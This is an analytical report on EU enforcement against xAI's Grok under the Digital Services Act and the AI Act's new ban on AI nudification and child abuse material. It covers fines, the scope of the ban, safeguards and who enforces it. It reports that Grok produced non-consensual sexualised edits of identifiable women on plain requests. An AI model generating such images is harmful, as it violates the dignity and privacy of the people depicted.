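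The limit on fines depends heavily on whose turnover counts, and the Commission's position is that it is the combined turnover of everything Musk ultimately controls. The Commission did not have to rely on this in 2025, because X supplied figures only for X Holdings and the three fines together came to less than 6% of that company's turnover, which must therefore have been at least €2 billion. This is why Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) could report that the fine was not based on Musk's wider business empire.

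Now that SpaceX owns xAI, and therefore X, SpaceX's revenue could count toward the provider's turnover even if the Commission stopped treating Musk as part of the provider. The turnover rules, which the DSA takes from EU merger law, combine the revenue of a company, its subsidiaries, its parents and its parents' other subsidiaries. The Commission also cites a February 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice took a similar approach to data protection fines. The judgment helps the Commission, but the General Court has not yet decided whether the approach is right for the DSA.

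Two other considerations could raise a fine over Grok. In 2025 the Commission reduced X's penalty because the DSA was new and nobody had been fined under it before. X could not use that argument as easily again. The Commission also found repetition irrelevant because there was no earlier decision against X. There is one now, though it concerns different duties.

### The pace of the case and the pressure from Washington

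The Commission promised to treat the Grok case "as a matter of priority" when it opened the investigation, but more than ten months later it had not published preliminary findings. Vergnolle still described the investigation as open on 3 December. In the 2023 case, the Commission issued preliminary findings on checkmarks, advertising and data access in just under seven months. It took almost 17 more months to reach a decision, partly because X obtained extensions and replied in September 2024 instead of August.

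Those breaches were comparatively easy to prove because officials could see most of them on X's website. The inquiries into how platforms assess and reduce risks have been slower. The Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings on scam advertisements. At that pace, preliminary findings on Grok would come in the second half of 2028. The Grok case should move faster because it is narrower and much of the evidence is public, but ten months is not unusually long for a case of this kind.

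Critics had complained about delay before the Grok case began. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the December 2025 fine in *EU stands up to Big Tech with €120 million fine to X* but said that it came "very late". Vergnolle doubts that the Commission will manage to enforce the DSA against more contested harms, such as disinformation, if it cannot do so effectively where child abuse images are involved. She also warns that the US administration is pressing European regulators to enforce the law less.

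Much of that pressure consists of accusations of censorship. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee published the confidential text of the X decision in late January 2026 and accused the Commission of "blaming Grok", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Decision Behind €120M Fine on Musk’s X Released by US Lawmakers*. Musk called the outcry over the images an "excuse for censorship". ADF International, a conservative legal group that supports X's court challenge, describes the DSA as a censorship law in *X challenges €120m fine under EU censorship law at top European court* (2026).

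The accusation does not fit the Grok images well. Child abuse images are illegal in the United States too, and a duty to test an image editor before launch does not stop anyone from expressing an opinion. The accusation deserves more attention in the recommender case, because the risks in Article 34 include effects on "civic discourse", and a regulator that judges how a platform ranks political posts could influence what people read. Article 34 also lists harm to freedom of expression as a risk, so X would have to consider both risks.

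The Commission has answered that it is enforcing its own laws within its own territory. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reported that, after the US request to intervene, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called making such laws the EU's "sovereign right" and said the Commission was acting "objectively, transparently and with a solid case". The claim of transparency is open to question because the Commission published its decision against X only in May 2026 (MLex, *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*, 2026), months after the House committee had released it.

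There is little public evidence that American pressure has stopped the Commission from acting. The Commission opened the Grok case less than two months after the fine angered Washington, and it issued its findings against Meta while the US government was asking to join X's side in court. It is much harder to tell from outside whether the pressure has affected the timing of the Grok case or will affect the size of any fine.

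## The dispute over using the Digital Services Act or the AI Act

On 26 January 2026, the day the Commission opened the Grok investigation, a European Parliament committee asked Commission officials whether existing law was enough to address nudification. More than 50 members had already written to ask the Commission whether the AI Act prohibited nudification apps or needed a new ban. They warned that focusing on large platforms could leave similar apps running elsewhere, according to Digital Watch's *EU lawmakers push limits on AI nudity apps*.

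Prabhat Agarwal, who heads the Commission's Digital Services and Platforms unit, told the committee that the DSA regulates a platform's systems and processes, not individual images. He said the fastest tool against illegal images was a removal order from a national authority, which a platform could carry out "within hours". The Commission had asked Google's and Apple's app stores about their policies on nudification apps, but an outright ban might be a matter for the AI Act. Andrews reports in *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps* that Agarwal also complained that companies contest the Commission's procedures more than the substance of its cases. Agarwal could not promise when the Grok case would end.

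The DSA can do more about Grok on X than Agarwal's answer suggests, though he was right about its limits. Law professor Guido Noto La Diega pointed out in the University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* that regulators can order a platform to change a feature like Grok or switch it off. The Commission could do this to X through interim measures or a final decision, but it has no such power over a small nudification website.

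Much of the disagreement arises because people who want the Commission to enforce the DSA are mostly thinking of Grok on X, while people who want a ban are mostly thinking of the tools that make sexualized images, wherever they run.

### What the AI Act offered before the ban

The AI Act's original bans, in Article 5, did not fit nudification. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) includes among them bans on systems that manipulate or exploit people. Those bans concern AI that distorts someone's behavior in a harmful way. Grok did not distort the behavior of the woman in the photograph, and the user who requested the image already wanted it.

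Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act as an adviser in Parliament, wrote that the law had no ban on such apps because member states in particular considered bans "almost toxic". It would have taken "a massive cross-country scandal", she wrote, for them to go that far. This explains the gap well but is a weak argument against filling it, because such a scandal had occurred by the time of the hearing.

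The Act's other duties were weaker, and the Commission or national authorities could enforce few of them in January.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans in Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; for older models, 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking and labelling of AI-made images | 2 August 2026; for machine-readable marks from existing systems, 2 December 2026 | The same dates |
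| New bans on intimate images and CSAM | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Besides the machine-readable marks, the labelling rules require professional users of image generators to tell people when an image is a deepfake, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. This would have done little for the women on X, because Grok's own account posted the pictures and anyone who saw them there could already tell they were AI-made.

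The duties on general-purpose models address the problem more directly because they concern what a model can do. However, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) points out that the code of practice lets each provider decide whether CSAM and non-consensual intimate images are among the risks it assesses and reduces. xAI's signature on the safety chapter therefore gave the Commission little to enforce, and many small nudification tools fall outside the code's safety duties.

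### A new ban or better enforcement

Vergnolle questions whether adding legal provisions is the best way forward when regulators could be "vigorously enforcing existing rules". Her argument is strong for the @grok account, because the DSA already required X to assess the image tools before launch, and a prompt decision could have forced changes months before any new law applied. A ban also depends on the same kind of enforcement she finds lacking.

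The argument for relying on the DSA is less convincing for tools outside X. X's duties as a platform under the DSA don't cover a private image made in Grok's separate app, however strictly the Commission enforces them. Vergnolle says that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed and market value. If so, there is a case for a rule that applies directly to the company that builds the tool.

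Seck and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, see the two laws as complementary. The DSA can cover images that people share on platforms and AI tools built into those platforms, while the AI Act can cover AI tools elsewhere. This seems the most accurate account of the law, though it doesn't settle which act the Commission should use first.

AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* goes further and calls for a ban on AI that can be used to create sexual deepfakes, including general-purpose software such as face-swapping apps. But almost any capable image generator could produce sexual deepfakes if its safeguards failed. Seck and Maier note that no safeguard can prevent them completely, so a ban based on capability alone would also prohibit tools whose makers had taken serious precautions.

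### How the ban became law

The European Commission published its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to simplify the AI Act, on 19 November 2025, about five weeks before the surge of images on X. After the scandal, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each added a ban to the proposal.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus with Arba Kokalari of Sweden, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law" on deepfakes and that the package was an opportunity to address it. It was also a fast route, because legislators wanted to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems before they took effect in August 2026. A separate bill would not have had that deadline.

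Parliament backed the ban in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*. The two institutions agreed on 7 May, as the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) announced. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, but companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

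EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that legislators should not have agreed to the package because it contained "highly dangerous substantive deregulatory moves". The package banned nudification tools, but it also delayed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The delay is a real drawback of the package, though it is not an argument against the ban itself.

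### What the ban covers

The final text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, adds two prohibitions to Article 5. They apply to AI systems that generate or manipulate:

- realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's consent;
- child sexual abuse material, as the EU's 2011 directive defines it.

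Consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must cover the generation or manipulation itself. A woman who posts a holiday photograph has not consented to a version that undresses her. The prohibition on child abuse material has no consent exception, but it allows police work and safety testing where national law permits them.

A company may not put such a system on the EU market if its intended purpose is to make this material. The prohibition also applies if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", users can get it without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, McNamara called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps". That description fits apps built to undress people, but for general-purpose tools the rule is closer to a duty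 to have working safeguards.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, such as training a model to refuse requests, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Companies must also correct misuse that they observe or others report. Seck and Maier had wanted providers to explain their safeguards in enough detail for outside experts to test them, but the new provisions do not require this.

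The ban therefore covers a general tool like Grok. In early January, Grok produced the images in response to plain requests, so the outcome was foreseeable and reproducible, and xAI would have had trouble defending its safeguards. It is harder to determine whether the images were explicit enough to fall under the ban.

The preamble limits intimate parts to the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. It expressly excludes realistic, partly nude pictures that show none of these. The ban therefore does not cover ordinary bikini edits, which made up much of what the @grok account posted. Seck and Maier had expected this from the drafts. The ban could cover edits with transparent clothing or dental floss, depending on what they show. For images outside the ban, the DSA is more useful, because some of its risk duties apply whether or not an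 image is illegal.

The AI Office may have a stronger AI Act case against Grok's separate app and website, since the material AI Forensics found there was far more explicit. It would still need to show that, after 2 December 2026, Grok could make such images of identifiable people without their consent. The January images can help show what xAI should have foreseen, but the ban did not apply when Grok made them.

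xAI might also argue that it put Grok on the market long before the ban. That argument looks weak. The Omnibus gives existing image generators extra time to add machine-readable marks but contains no similar exception for the new bans, and a new version of Grok could count as a new system.

The Next Web also objects that a ban aimed at apps misses the models behind them. It cites an AI Forensics audit of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and run small apps called Spaces. Only 3% of the audited Spaces moderated their own output. The ban is worded more broadly than this criticism implies, because it covers any AI system with inadequate safeguards, and the preamble mentions open-source releases. It could cover a Space that undresses people on request, but a model that someone must first build into a tool is harder to fit under a ban on "systems".

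The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Its earlier guidelines on prohibited practices were not binding, so the courts will probably ultimately decide what counts as an adequate safeguard.

### Who would enforce it against X

*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) calls national market surveillance authorities "the primary enforcers". This is true for most nudification sites but not for Grok. The amended Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive power over an AI system when the same corporate group makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, or when the system is part of a very large online platform.

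Grok on X meets both conditions, and the separate app meets the one about common ownership. In June, Tech Policy Press's *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* reported that, according to a national regulator, the EU had not yet fully defined how national authorities and the AI Office would divide the work. The final text leaves little doubt about which of them is responsible for Grok. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

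The AI Office can demand information, inspect premises, require access to an AI system and order a company to keep its records. It can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the ban. The DSA's limit is 6%, so the maximum fine gives little reason to prefer one law over the other.

A better reason to use the AI Act is that the AI Office would not have to show that xAI had assessed the risk badly. A DSA case depends partly on X's internal reasoning about risk. Under the AI Act, officials could start by giving Grok a set of requests and recording what it produces, though they would still need technical argument to prove that its safeguards were inadequate.

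Both laws can apply to the same conduct. For AI systems built into very large platforms, the preamble makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry", but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. If one authority has already fined a company, the other must take that fine into account so that the total remains proportionate.

According to the preamble, officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The AI Office therefore could not automatically use the Grok records that X has had to keep since January in an AI Act case. It would have to gather its own evidence, though it could order xAI to keep records and request them.

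### One request under both laws

A user might give an AI tool a photograph of a clothed, identifiable woman and have it produce a realistic image of her naked without her consent. How the law applies depends on where this happens and, under the AI Act, on when.

| Where the user makes the request | DSA, before and after 2 December 2026 | AI Act before 2 December | AI Act from 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
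| In public, to @grok on X | X must assess and reduce the risk, and deal with reports of the image | Model duties; some labelling duties from August 2026 | Banned if safeguards are inadequate; AI Office enforces |
| In Grok's separate app | No platform duties while the image stays private, on AI Forensics' interpretation | Model duties; some labelling duties from August 2026 | Banned if safeguards are inadequate; AI Office enforces |
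| On a nudification website | Few or no duties for the site; large app stores and search engines must reduce the risk of spreading such tools | Some labelling duties from August 2026 | Banned because of its purpose; usually national authorities enforce |

The DSA column needs only one date because the ban did not change the DSA. On X, the ban gives the Commission a second legal basis for a case it could already bring. The ban matters much more for the separate app and the website, where no rule directly prohibited the tool before.

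If the user asks for an ordinary bikini instead, the AI Act ban no longer covers the image. The ban would still cover the nudification website, because the site's purpose is to make naked pictures, but it would not cover Grok if Grok's safeguards reliably stopped anything more explicit. X would still have its duties under the DSA.

The ban also does little about users who request such images. The new rules prohibit "deployers" from using a system to make such material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who uses AI to undress a woman in a photograph for amusement is probably excluded, so prosecutors would have to rely on national criminal law. The woman can complain to the authorities about the tool or go to court, but removing a picture that is already online still depends on the DSA and national law.

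### The first days of the ban

On 2 December the Commission sent DSA requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and what they were doing to stop people from downloading illegal apps, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Euronews' *EU ban on sexualised AI deepfakes takes effect* (2026) also reported the questions to Google, Apple and Meta. The announcement did not include an AI Act investigation of Grok.

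According to Agarwal, the Commission had already asked Google and Apple about such apps by January. Asking again more than ten months later suggests that the first exchange did not settle the matter. The second request also shows that the Commission still needs the DSA to achieve the purpose of the new ban, since the AI Act covers the makers and professional users of nudification tools, while the DSA covers the large services that lead people to them.

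McNamara's claim on the eve of the ban that legislators were now "stopping it at source" was premature. The think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, in research for Green members of Parliament, found that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still reachable in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December. The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

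Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who has been targeted by deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". A check on the first afternoon is too early to judge the regulators, who could not have completed a case within hours, but it shows that most of the leading sites did not withdraw voluntarily despite more than four months' notice after the law entered into force.

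The one site that appeared to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law. Operators outside the EU may be harder to fine. If they ignore national authorities, using the DSA to put pressure on app stores and search engines may do more to keep people in the EU from finding their tools.
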